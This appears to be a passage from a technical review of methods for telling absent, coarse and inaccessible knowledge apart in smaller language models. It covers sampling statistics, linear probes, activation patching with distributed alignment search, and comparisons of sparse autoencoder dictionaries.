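Questions that the small models answer correctly in half the runs are more informative. Five of the ten pretrained models might answer correctly after every fine-tuning run and the other five never, or all ten might answer correctly after about half of their fine-tuning runs. Zhong and colleagues' method separates these cases by dividing the variance into a part due to pretraining and a part due to fine-tuning. In the first case, the pretraining variance is 0.25 and the fine-tuning variance is 0. In the second,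 the pretraining variance is about 0 and the fine-tuning variance is about 0.25.

Across the tasks, the fine-tuning variance was two to eight times as large as the pretraining variance. On the sentence task, the fine-tuning variance was 0.036 and the pretraining variance 0.017 for the smallest models, compared with 0.043 and 0.007 for the largest. So most of the inconsistency came from the same pretrained model giving different results after different fine-tuning runs, which looks more like imprecise knowledge than a skill that some models had and others lacked. But these tasks involve judging sentences rather than recalling facts, and fine-tuning teaches part of the skill.

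The addition experiment by Zhao and colleagues had the opposite pattern. Networks of the same size split into those that could add long numbers and those that mostly could not. The researchers also followed single seeds across network sizes, as if they had trained only one network of each size. Performance jumped at one size with some seeds and improved smoothly with others.

### Sampling many answers

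When a developer does not reveal a model's probabilities, researchers can ask the model the same question many times and count the right answers. This also works for long reasoning problems, where a model can reach the answer by too many routes for anyone to add up their probabilities.

The number of samples limits what such a count can detect. Schaeffer and colleagues compare this to tossing a coin: after F tosses, the estimated chance of heads can only be a multiple of 1/F. Suppose a small model gives the right answer 1% of the time, and a model that was only guessing would do so 0.1% of the time. With a success rate of r, the chance of at least one right answer in n samples is

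1 − (1 − r)^n,

and the chance of at least two is

1 − (1 − r)^n − n × r × (1 − r)^(n−1).

The table gives the chance that each model would pass three possible tests.

| Samples | Right answers required | Guessing model passes | 1% model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 300 | 2 | 3.7% | 80% |
| 630 | 3 | 2.6% | 95% |

It therefore takes about 300 samples to tell the two apart with moderate confidence and about 630 to do so reliably. A single right answer in 100 samples is weak evidence, because a model that guessed on 1,000 questions, with 100 samples for each, would get at least one right answer on about 95 of them.

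Even the strictest of these tests can mislead when researchers apply it to many questions. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the small model has a real 1% success rate on 10 and guesses on the rest. With 630 samples per question, about 26 of the guessed questions would pass, along with 9 or 10 of the other 10, so almost three quarters of the passes would be luck. Taking another 630 samples for each question that passed would remove nearly all of the lucky passes and keep about 9 of the real ones.

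The guessing rate may also be wrong. If a model answers "1850" 3% of the time when asked when any American town was founded, its answers will look like partial knowledge of each town founded in 1850. Researchers can check by asking about invented towns and counting how often the model still answers "1850".

If a model gives no right answers in 300 samples, a success rate of 1% is unlikely, since a model with that rate would fail all 300 only about 5% of the time. But a rate of 0.1% is still quite possible. Sampling can therefore put an upper limit on how often a model succeeds, but it can't show that the model never succeeds.

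A model with a well-developed skill can still have a low success rate on problems that take many steps. In long multiplication, for example, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete 20 steps without error only about 1% of the time. For problems like this, researchers should also read the working, because a model can reach the right answer by making two mistakes that cancel out, or by guessing after faulty reasoning.

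### Changing the prompt or fine-tuning the model

A model may fail a question because it gives the wrong kind of answer. Rewording the question, adding a few worked examples, or fine-tuning the model (training it briefly on more data) can correct this. If the small model then gives the exact answer, the first test may have failed to bring out knowledge it already had. If it gives the right decade under every prompt but never the right year, it more likely has only approximate knowledge. If it still does no better than the baseline after all these changes, there is stronger evidence that the knowledge is missing.

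Trying many prompts can also raise a score by luck. On 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, a model that guesses will average 25%. If a researcher tries 20 prompts and the guesses are independent each time, the best prompt will score about 33%. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and measuring its effect on another.

The harder problem is to tell whether the extra help brought out information the model already had or taught it something new, though this is fairly easy with arbitrary facts. A researcher can fine-tune the small model on the founding years of 50 institutions and test it on 50 others. The model can learn almost nothing about the second group from the first, except the general period in which such institutions tend to open, and a baseline can account for that. Any further improvement on the second group must come from information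 the model already had.

Holding back some questions doesn't work as well for rules, because a model can learn from examples of one sum how to do another. But the amount of information in the examples limits what it can learn from them. In Huang and colleagues' comparison task, the model has to know the order of 100 tokens. There are 100! possible orders, so specifying one takes about 525 bits. An example that gives only the result of one comparison provides at most 1 bit, so 50 of them couldn't even specify which tokens belong in the upper half of the order, which takes about 96 bits. If a small model could compare nearly any two tokens after seeing only 50 examples, it must already have known most of the order.

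This limit is less useful when the rule is short. For instance, a few examples might teach a model to reverse a word if it can already handle the letters. In such cases, a researcher could give the same fine-tuning to a comparison model whose earlier training data contained nothing relevant. If both models learn equally quickly, the fine-tuning probably taught the skill. If only the small model under test improves, it probably learned something relevant in its earlier training.

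One round of fine-tuning isn't enough for either purpose. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, changing only the fine-tuning seed altered between 7% and 9% of the answers, so a model that answers a particular question correctly after one round may get it wrong after another.

### Where a 13-billion-parameter model predicts text better

These methods require someone to choose the questions. In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) instead looked for kinds of text that one model predicts better than another. For both Llama 2 and OLMo 2, they compared the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions on about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and other text.

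Their method has four steps.

1. It describes each word with 768 numbers from a separate language model, which reflect the word's meaning and context, and adds the probabilities that the two models under comparison gave to it.
2. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these descriptions from a dictionary of 3,000 entries, using about 50 for each word. It does not examine the activations of either model under comparison.
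3. For each entry, the method collects up to 50 words that activate it most strongly. It keeps the group if the median difference in probability is more than 0.1, or if one model typically gives the word more than 2.7 times the probability that the other does.
4. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describes what the words in the group have in common, and the researchers check its descriptions.

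The larger Llama 2 model's average loss was about 0.17 bits per word lower than the smaller one's. The method found eight groups that the larger model predicted better, including informal dialogue and the punctuation of bibliographies, and five that the smaller model predicted better, mostly involving tabs in stories. In the OLMo 2 comparison, the larger model was better at predicting double commas in church registers and the spelling "wood" for "would" in informal or historical writing.

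The size of these differences hints at what the smaller model lacks. In one of the two double-comma groups, the median difference in probability was 0.63, and the larger model typically gave the comma eight times the probability. If both figures describe the same typical case, the smaller model gave it about 9% and the larger one 72%. For "wood", the same calculation gives about 0.9% and 4%. Both patterns are unusual enough that, at these probabilities, the smaller model probably had some sense of when to expect them. That suggests coarse knowledge, but confirming it would require a baseline, which the method doesn't include.

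The method is better at finding widespread habits of writing than individual facts. Suppose that, out of 100 founding years, a larger model has learned 40 that a smaller one lacks, and the two models predict the other 60 equally well. If the autoencoder puts all 100 in one group, the median difference is zero, so the method discards the group and misses the 40 new facts. If the larger model were instead a little more precise about every year, the group could pass.

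The autoencoder might also separate the 40 from the rest, because the two models' probabilities make up 70% of the magnitude of its input. The result would then look like a consistent advantage on one kind of text, even though the method had sorted the words by which model did better.

Some of the descriptions are also less reliable than the groups. After Tjuatja and Neubig removed words that did not fit their group's description, five of the thirteen Llama 2 groups no longer met either threshold. In a group described as about landscapes, the median difference in probability fell to 0.003. The groups also varied with the seed used to train the autoencoder, and the study compared only one model of each size. The method is therefore best for suggesting differences to test separately.

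### Where larger models reason better

In *Where Larger Models Excel*, Lin and Huang (2026) looked for differences in reasoning. They compared Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models with 20 billion and 120 billion, on problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming. On average, the larger Qwen3 model scored about 6 points higher than the smaller one, and the larger GPT-OSS model about 7 points higher.

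Each model attempted each of 2,919 problems ten times. The researchers kept the problems that the larger model solved at least six more times than the smaller one, which left 115 for Qwen3 and 106 for GPT-OSS. Luck can't explain most of these gaps. Even if two equally good models had a 50% chance on every problem, which would produce the most accidental gaps, only about 17 problems would pass this filter.

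Gemini 3 Pro then compared a successful attempt by the larger model with a failed one by the smaller model and listed the larger model's advantages. After sorting nearly 2,000 such descriptions for each pair of models, Lin and Huang concluded that the main advantage was what they call constraint-guided reasoning. The larger models were better at identifying the conditions an answer had to meet and using them to rule out possibilities, while the smaller ones relied more on trial and error.

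Lin and Huang interpret the smaller models' failures as "fundamental capability deficits" because the first mistake on a given problem usually came at the same stage, such as turning the problem into mathematics or carrying out the calculation. They measured this with an index that is 0 if every first mistake comes at the same stage and 1 if the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible over five stages. The averages for different subjects and models ranged from 0.05 to 0.27.

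This shows that the mistakes followed a pattern, but an unreliable skill would produce the same pattern. For example, a student who understands long division but often subtracts incorrectly will make nearly all of her mistakes during the calculation. The index also uses broad stages, so quite different mistakes can count as the same kind.

The selection rule also allows problems that the smaller model solves some of the time, such as in four attempts out of ten, if the larger model solves them every time. The smaller model may well have the skill these problems require but use it inconsistently. However, Gemini 3 Pro received only the smaller model's failed attempts. The prompt also identified which model was right, which encourages Gemini to treat whatever the smaller model did differently as a weakness.

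A more direct test would compare the smaller model's successful attempts with its failures. If it ruled out possibilities systematically when it succeeded and used trial and error when it failed, the larger model's advantage would be greater reliability. If it succeeded only through lucky trial and error, the larger model would probably have a way of reasoning that the smaller one lacks.

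## What probes and interventions can show

To distinguish inaccessible knowledge from absent knowledge, researchers can train a probe, a small predictor that estimates one property from a model's activations rather than its answers.

Suppose the property is an institution's founding year. The researcher runs the names of several thousand institutions through the model and records the activations at one layer for the last token of each name. A linear probe multiplies each number in this list by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant, to predict the year. The researcher chooses the weights that minimise

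sum of (true year − predicted year)² + λ × sum of (weights)²

on some of the institutions, and tests the probe on the others. The second part of the formula discourages large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit accidents in the training examples, and λ sets how strongly it does so.

If the small model answers wrongly and a larger one correctly, the probe's readings from the small model suggest an explanation.

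- Readings no better than a baseline's suggest that the knowledge is absent.
- Readings that beat the baseline but miss by decades suggest that it is coarse.
- Accurate readings, despite the wrong answers, suggest that it is inaccessible.

A graded property, such as a year or a position on a map, suits this purpose because the size of the error distinguishes a near miss from a wild guess.

### Maps and dates in Llama 2

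In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained such probes on Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. For each of six properties, they collected about 20,000 to 40,000 names or headlines. They tested each probe on examples it had not seen and measured R², the share of the variation in the true values that the probe accounts for. Always predicting the average scores about 0, and perfect predictions score 1.

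The last two columns of the table convert R² into bits gained over always predicting the average. The conversion is ½ log₂(1/(1 − R²)), which assumes that the true values and the errors both follow a bell curve.

| Property | R², 7B | R², 13B | R², 70B | Bits, 7B | Bits, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of places worldwide | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Position of places in the US | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
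| Position of places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Year a historical figure died | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Date of news headlines | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The smallest model beat the baseline on every property, and the tenfold increase in size added only about 0.1 to 0.4 bits, which looks more like greater precision than new knowledge. But Gurnee and Tegmark had filtered out obscure places, the ones a small model is most likely not to know. The world map, for example, includes only places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years.

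The New York places are more obscure, and their average score is ambiguous. A probe would score 0.22 if it located every place imprecisely, with errors 88% as large as those from always guessing the average position, or if it located 22% of the places exactly and guessed the average position for the rest. The rise to 0.36 could therefore mean that the largest model encodes every position a little more precisely, or that it encodes the exact positions of another 14% of the places. Distinguishing the two would require looking at the errors on individual places.

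Always predicting the average is also a weak baseline, because the names of places, like those of people, carry clues. Gurnee and Tegmark found that their probes' predictions improved steadily through the first half of the layers, which suggests that the models add to the information in the tokens. But some of the improvement may come only from combining a name's tokens.

The probes recovered much more information from Llama 2 than from Pythia. The researchers suspect this is because Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. A probe may therefore perform poorly because the model is undertrained rather than too small.

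### What the probe may have learned by itself

Because a probe trains on the true values, it may have learned for itself some of what it seems to read in the model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) recounts how Hewitt and Liang showed in 2019 that a probe can learn the task itself. They used control tasks, which replace the real labels with arbitrary ones. If a probe does almost as well on the arbitrary labels, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the model.

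This control works best when the same items, such as common words, appear in both training and testing, because the probe can then memorise their labels. It is less informative for founding years. If the test uses institutions the probe has never seen, nothing could predict their arbitrarily assigned years, so the control would always score at chance.

With facts, the greater danger is that the probe itself learns a general pattern. Suppose a model has a feature for each country but none for position. A probe could learn where each country lies and put every French town in the middle of France. The model would supply only the country, and the probe would supply the location. A larger model with extra features for regions would let the probe place towns more accurately, so new features in a model can make a probe's readings more precise.

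To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries, boroughs or centuries out of the probe's training. They measured the error for each place as the proportion of places whose readings were closer to its true position than its own reading was. A perfect reading scores 0 and a random one 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, leaving out a place's country raised the average error on the world map from 0.07 to 0.16, and leaving out its borough raised the error in New York from 0.26 to 0.43. For the years in which people died, leaving out the century made almost no difference. The probe therefore seems to supply much of the New York map, while the scale of years seems to come from the model. On the world map, the 7-billion-parameter model's errors were nearly the same as the larger model's (0.07 and 0.17), so by this measure the extra size hardly helped.

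Probes are also hard to compare across model sizes because larger models have wider activations. A probe has one weight for each number in the activations, so it has 4,096 weights for the smallest of these models and 8,192 for the largest. If 10,000 names had arbitrary labels, a probe without the penalty on large weights would still account for about 41% of the variation in its training labels in the smallest model and 82% in the largest. On new names, both probes would do worse than guessing the average. A fair comparison between sizes therefore uses only results on names the probes were not trained on.

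Gurnee and Tegmark also trained probes on only the directions along which the activations varied most, so these probes had a hundredth to a thousandth as many weights. The probes needed far fewer directions to put their readings in the right order than to give the right values. The researchers take this as evidence that the models represent space and time, and that the probe uses its other weights to convert the model's scale into degrees or years.

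Description-length probing, which Voita and Titov proposed in 2020, takes into account how much a probe has to learn. In one version, the probe predicts each batch of labels before training on it, and the researcher adds up the losses. Suppose the labels indicate whether each of 1,000 institutions opened in the earlier or later half of a period. Encoding these labels without any information from the model takes 1,000 bits. A probe trained on one model's activations reaches 90% accuracy after 50 examples, while a probe trained on another's needs 800. If each probe guesses until then, and each later label takes 0.47 bits, the totals are about 496 and 894 bits. Both probes end with the same accuracy, but the distinction is much easier to extract from the first model's activations.

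*Representations as Language* (Conklin and Smith, 2024) analyzes a model's activations without a probe. It sorts the values in each dimension into bins, then measures how much knowing a label, such as the input word, narrows down the bin. The paper applies this method to small models with widths of 64, 128 and 256, trained to convert sentences into formal expressions. The larger models eventually compressed their activations more, meaning that the values were less evenly spread over the available range. This could make features clearer, if each cluster tightens around its own feature, or it could mean that the model has discarded distinctions. The method examines one dimension at a time, so it can miss a feature that is spread over many.

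### When a linear probe finds nothing

A linear probe can miss information that is fully present in a model's activations. Suppose two neurons have the same sign for public universities and opposite signs for private ones, and the two possible sign combinations within each group are equally common. Multiplying the two activations separates the groups perfectly, but a linear probe can only use a weighted sum, and no weighted sum of the two separates them.

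The same limitation can make exact information look coarse. If a model arranges the values from 0 to 99 around a circle, like the features that Huang and colleagues looked for in OLMo models, the position determines the value. But a weighted sum of the two coordinates accounts for only about 61% of the variation in the values, because 99 and 0 are next to each other.

A nonlinear probe can find patterns that a linear probe misses, though it can also learn more of the task by itself. When Gurnee and Tegmark replaced their linear probes with small neural networks, R² rose by at most 0.02 and sometimes fell. The networks therefore found little information about space and time that the linear probes had missed.

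A failed probe is also evidence only about the layer, token and context that was tested. Putting ten random tokens before a name made probes of the largest Llama 2 model noticeably less accurate, and probes predicted the dates of headlines better from a full stop added after the last word than from the last word itself. If a probe of a small model does no better than chance, the model is more likely to lack the information, but several kinds of probe should fail at several places before anyone relies on that result.

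### Recognising an answer without producing it

Instead of reading a fact directly, a probe can judge proposed answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used this method to look for hidden knowledge, which they define as knowledge that shows up better in a model's internal state than in its output probabilities. Their measure is

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer).

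Researchers asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. A linear probe then used the model's activations to score each answer. The probe had been trained on other questions, mostly ones whose answers the model knew.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Google's Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1.2%, and in 1,000 attempts it never produced the more exact answer, "Volvo Buses". The list had two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right answer and a wrong one. The output probabilities ranked the right answer above the wrong one in three of the eight pairs (K = 0.375), while the probe did so in all eight.

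Across the three models, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best of three scores based on output probabilities. On 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model gave that answer a probability below 1% and never produced a right answer in 1,000 samples. A model can therefore have some knowledge of an answer even when it repeatedly answers wrongly.

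Luck probably explains few of these cases. The models failed in all 1,000 attempts on 56% of the questions, and the probe ranked the right answer first on about a sixth of those. A random ranking would do that well only if a typical list had about five different wrong answers, and 1,000 samples should usually contain more.

But recognising an answer takes less information than producing it. Picking the right author from a list of 100 takes 6.6 bits, while picking one from a million takes about 20. A model that knew only an author's period and language might recognise the right name without having stored the answer. The wrong answers came from the model's own samples, so they probably fitted much of what it knew. That makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Some of what Gekhman and colleagues call perfect knowledge may be coarse knowledge that was enough to tell the right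 answer from the wrong ones.

If a larger model answered these questions correctly, a test based on answers would count them all as new facts, even though the smaller model had at least part of the information. But for most failures, this probe detected no sign that the model could pick out the right answer. The models' ordinary answers were right 21% of the time. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest raised this to 24%, or to 32% when the right answer was always on the list, which still left about two thirds of the questions wrong.

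The study doesn't show whether hidden knowledge shrinks as models grow, because the method required too much computation to test larger ones. Size is probably not the only influence on hidden knowledge, since the probe's advantage was 57% for Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) but only 14% for Llama 3 (8 billion).

### Knowing that there is an answer

A small model may also represent that a question has a definite answer without knowing the answer. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, give the example of Vänern, a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, while "Vänern is" could continue in many ways. A model might be equally uncertain about both, but more knowledge would help only in the first case.

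The researchers used a larger model to tell the cases apart. They selected tokens from recent Wikipedia articles where Meta's original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4 to 8 equally likely tokens. They then trained a linear probe on this smaller model's activations to predict whether a larger LLaMA would be almost certain of the next token or about as uncertain as the smaller model.

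Given one token of each kind, the probe was right 94% of the time in picking the one on which the 30-billion-parameter model was almost certain. The figure was 93% for the 65-billion-parameter model, and 87% when a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model was used to predict a 12-billion-parameter one. Choosing by the small models' own uncertainty was little better than chance. The LLaMA probes, though trained only on Wikipedia, were right 82% and 79% of the time on computer code.

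These figures exclude borderline tokens. Including them lowered the accuracy of the probe for the 65-billion-parameter model from about 85% to 75%.

The small model therefore has some information about where its own knowledge falls short. But the probe predicts the larger model's confidence, not its answer. Recognising that a sentence calls for a date or a surname might be enough to predict that confidence, and a baseline that lacks the specific fact could do this. So the small model may lack the answer entirely or know it only coarsely.

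It is more useful for finding tokens that more knowledge would help to predict, though it misses facts that neither model knows.

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no trained probe. They gave the small model a passage completed with one of its own guesses, followed by the original passage again. They expected the model to copy the guess more readily if it was missing a fact than if many continuations were acceptable. This method picked the right token in 68% to 71% of pairs when the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA was the small model, but it failed on Pythia. Since the guess doesn't have to be correct, the method measures how easily a model copies a suggestion rather than which facts it has learned.

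### Swapping part of a model's state

Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Researchers can check by swapping part of the activations between inputs, as Huang and colleagues did with a single direction in an OLMo model. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for learning which part to swap.

1. Choose pairs of inputs that call for different answers, such as questions about the first and second presidents. One input in each pair is the base and the other is the source.
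2. Run the model on both and record its state, the list of activations at one layer and token. Call the states h(base) and h(source), and their difference Δ.
3. Choose a direction d of length 1 and replace the base state's reading along it with the source state's. The new state is h(base) + (d · Δ)d.
4. Run the rest of the model from the new state and measure how far the output moves towards the source's answer.
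5. Adjust d to make the source's answer more likely, repeat this over many pairs, and test the result on new ones.

Even if swapping a single direction changes the answer as expected, the model may not represent the property along that direction. So if the swap works in a large model and fails in a small one, the large model could seem to have a new feature when it doesn't.

Tanyel and Ayvaz show why the conclusion may be wrong. They compared DAS with whole-state patching, which copies the entire source state without any training. DAS often changed the output more, even though it copied only part of the same state.

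A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the source state differs from the base state by Δ = (1, 0), and the output rises by the sum of the changes in the two coordinates. Copying the whole state raises the output by 1. Swapping only the component along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises it by 1.21, because this also changes the second coordinate, where the source and base states don't differ. Swapping only the component at right angles to that direction lowers the output by 0.21. The two effects add up to 1, so the first exceeds the effect of copying the whole state only because the second is negative.

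If the output depended only on the second coordinate, copying the whole state would have no effect, but swapping along the direction halfway between the two coordinates would still raise the output by 0.5. DAS would then have found a direction that changes the answer but that the model doesn't use for these inputs.

When a single direction in the state determines the output, the largest effect that swapping one direction can have, as a multiple of the whole state's effect, is approximately

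½ × (1 + 1/cos θ),

where θ is the angle between that direction and the average change in the state. In the last state before the output, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, which gives a multiple of 3.3. DAS reached medians of 1.6 to 3.0 in the 14 models tested, which ranged from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the whole state's effect, it typically came within 3%. Most of the excess therefore came from rewarding DAS for larger effects.

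An excess of this size could make coarse knowledge look inaccessible. Suppose a small model favours Washington over Adams by 30 to 1 when asked for the first president and by 6 to 1 when asked for the second. The second question raises the odds of Adams over Washington fivefold, but the model still gets it wrong. A learned direction with three times that effect on the log odds would multiply the odds by 125 instead of 5, and the model would favour Adams by about 4 to 1. A researcher might conclude that the model already knew the right answer but could not access it, when the question had only shifted the model weakly towards Adams.

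### A bias that grows with model size

Tanyel and Ayvaz also compared model sizes within three families. The table gives the median change from the smallest to the largest of three sizes, always relative to the effect of copying the whole state. The last column covers only RAVEL, a set of tasks about the attributes of things, such as the language people speak in a city.

| Family | Sizes | Largest possible effect | Effect of DAS | DAS on RAVEL |
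|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410 million to 6.9 billion | +24% | +16% | +9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 to 7 billion | +30% | +18% | −1% |
| Llama 3 | 1 to 8 billion | +41% | +29% | −3% |

In Qwen2.5, the effect of DAS grew by another 9% between 7 and 32 billion parameters. A researcher who relied on DAS alone might think that the larger models had isolated the same features more clearly or, when using a fixed threshold to count features, that the larger models had new features.

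A small change in geometry is enough to produce this growth. In Qwen2.5, the median predicted maximum rose from 3.15 to 4.06 times the whole state's effect, which by the formula above corresponds to the angle widening from about 79 to 82 degrees.

In the RAVEL column, which is the most relevant to factual knowledge, the bias barely grew except in Pythia. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the researchers kept only the RAVEL questions that each model passed, so models of different sizes answered different questions. The evidence that the bias grows with size also has weaknesses. In Qwen2.5 and Llama, the increase from the smallest size to the middle one depends on CausalGym, a collection of 29 grammatical tasks, and the largest models in both families differ in design from the smaller ones.

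Control tasks, which test a method on arbitrary labels, remove some of the bias. On CausalGym, distributed alignment search (DAS) scored two to three times as high as whole-state patching. But when each method's score on arbitrary labels was subtracted, DAS was ahead on the median task only at the two smallest of nine model sizes.

The size comparison covers only the last state before the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz mapped the earlier layers of six models with up to 1 billion parameters in detail. DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 places they tested. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input. Four larger models gave similar results on three tasks, too few to test whether the bias in these layers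 depends on size.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of whole-state patching alongside every learned effect. If copying the whole state has no effect in a small model but DAS has a clear one, the DAS result is not evidence that the model normally uses the information at that point. But whole-state patching can't replace DAS, because it shows how much of the difference between two inputs passes through a state, not which features carry it.

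## Comparing the features of two models

Probes and swaps test for properties that a researcher has named in advance, such as the year an institution opened, so they can't reveal that a larger model represents something nobody thought to look for. Finding that requires a list of each model's features, which researchers usually make with a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

### How a sparse autoencoder works

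An SAE is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. The SAE works in two steps:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations at one layer, and f has one number for each latent. The function σ sets negative numbers to zero, and training makes most of the numbers in f zero for any given input. Each latent also has a direction, which is a column of W_dec. The reconstruction x̂ adds up these directions, each multiplied by its latent's number, plus a constant. Training minimises

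|x − x̂|² + λ × (penalty for active latents),

so the SAE has to reconstruct the activations accurately while using few latents at a time. Some versions have no penalty and simply keep the k largest numbers for each input. A variant called BatchTopK keeps k per input on average.

Researchers interpret a latent by reading the text that activates it most, but a latent is an entry in the SAE's dictionary and need not correspond to a feature of the model. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), SAEs explained an average of 75% of the variance in the activations of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, and 71% in a copy whose parameters were random except in the embedding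 layer. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the latents reflect anything the model has learned.

### Adding latents from a larger dictionary

The researcher chooses how many latents an SAE has, and a larger dictionary reconstructs the activations better. It might do this by including features that the smaller dictionary lacks or by describing the same features more finely. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) introduces SAE stitching, which tests for this difference by adding a latent from the larger dictionary to the smaller one. The latent is novel if the reconstruction improves. If the reconstruction gets worse, the latent repeats information that the smaller dictionary already had and is called a reconstruction latent.

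Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the small dictionary has only one latent, with direction (1, 0). Its best reconstruction is (3, 0), with a squared error of 16. Here are three latents one could add.

- A latent with direction (0, 1) and a value of 4 makes the reconstruction (3, 4), which is perfect. This latent is novel.
- A second latent with direction (1, 0) and a value of 3 makes it (6, 0), and the error rises to 25. This latent is a repeat, so it should replace the old one instead of joining it.
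- A latent with direction (0.6, 0.8) and a value of 5 makes it (6, 4), and the error falls to 9. This latent counts as novel, although part of what it contributes was already there.

Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues instead find the highest cosine similarity between the new latent's direction and any direction in the smaller dictionary. If that similarity is below a threshold, they classify the latent as novel. They set the threshold at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Google's Gemma 2 after looking at which latents improved the reconstruction.

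Simple geometry may explain both numbers. Suppose the new latent would reconstruct the activation perfectly by itself, and the small dictionary captures only the part along one existing direction, whose cosine similarity with the new latent is c. The squared error, as a share of the activation's squared length, is 1 − c² before the new latent is added and c² afterwards, so adding it helps only if c is below 0.71. If the new latent overlaps equally with three existing directions at right angles to each other, the limit drops to 0.41. The right threshold therefore depends on how many existing latents a new one overlaps with, which its highest similarity to any one of them doesn't measure.

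### What the larger dictionaries contained

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, doubling the dictionary size each time, from 768 to 98,304 latents. The average reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while the number of latents active at once stayed around 40.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these activated on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's error exceeded the larger one's by 0.77 on text where this latent was active and by 0.48 elsewhere.

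Adding all the novel latents reduced the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%. The larger dictionary's error was 18% lower than the smaller one's original error, so missing features seem to explain about half the gap. This is a rough estimate, because adding latents also lets more of them be active at once.

The contribution of the reconstruction latents is less clear. When Leask and colleagues swapped them in for their counterparts, each input needed fewer latents. They report both that these swaps reduced the error on average and that swaps generally increased it. Both could be true if a few very helpful swaps outweighed many slightly harmful ones. Otherwise, the finer latents mainly describe the same information more compactly, which isn't greater precision.

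Even when two dictionaries were the same size, about 94% of the latents in one had a close counterpart in the other, so about 6% would count as novel. This mismatch can't explain a figure of 43%, but in a dictionary of 98,304 latents it would amount to nearly 6,000 apparently new features.

### Splitting "Einstein" into simpler parts

A larger dictionary can also gain latents without gaining information. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two for a blue square. A larger one could have nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one. Training rewards the second arrangement because fewer latents are active, but the nine latents hold no more information about colour or shape than the six.

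This differs from feature splitting, in which a broad latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues cite an example from earlier work, in which a latent for text in base64, a way of encoding data as characters, split into one that responded to letters, one to digits and one to encoded ordinary text.

To find combined latents, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of the 49,152 latents in one of their dictionaries. The meta-SAE used about four of its 2,304 entries to rebuild each direction. The parts it found in a latent for Einstein included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", and those in a latent for rugby included sports, Ireland and words beginning with R.

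These descriptions were informative enough that GPT-4o-mini, given the parts of a latent, picked the right latent from a list of five 73% of the time. The parts also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries, which suggests that large dictionaries partly recombine what smaller ones contain.

This weakens any count of new features that relies on the cosine shortcut. Suppose the direction for Einstein is an equal mix of four simpler directions at right angles to each other. Its cosine similarity with each is 0.5, which is below the threshold of 0.7 used for GPT-2, so the shortcut counts it as novel. But a smaller dictionary with all four active could already reconstruct it perfectly. Adding the Einstein direction would make the reconstruction worse, so the full test would not count it as novel.

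However, the decomposition doesn't show that the Einstein latent is redundant. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions it was trained on. A dictionary with only "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" could not represent the difference between Einstein and Max Planck, so the unexplained part may contain what is specific to Einstein. The meta-SAE may also just have been too small to explain more. As with the founding years, the number of new things depends on what counts as one thing, and Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size provides the correct units.

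A more basic limitation is that all eight dictionaries describe the same model. GPT-2 small did not change when the dictionary grew from 768 latents to 98,304, so a novel latent in this study is new to the dictionary but captures information the model already had. Two dictionaries for Gemma 2 gave similar results, but they also describe a single model.

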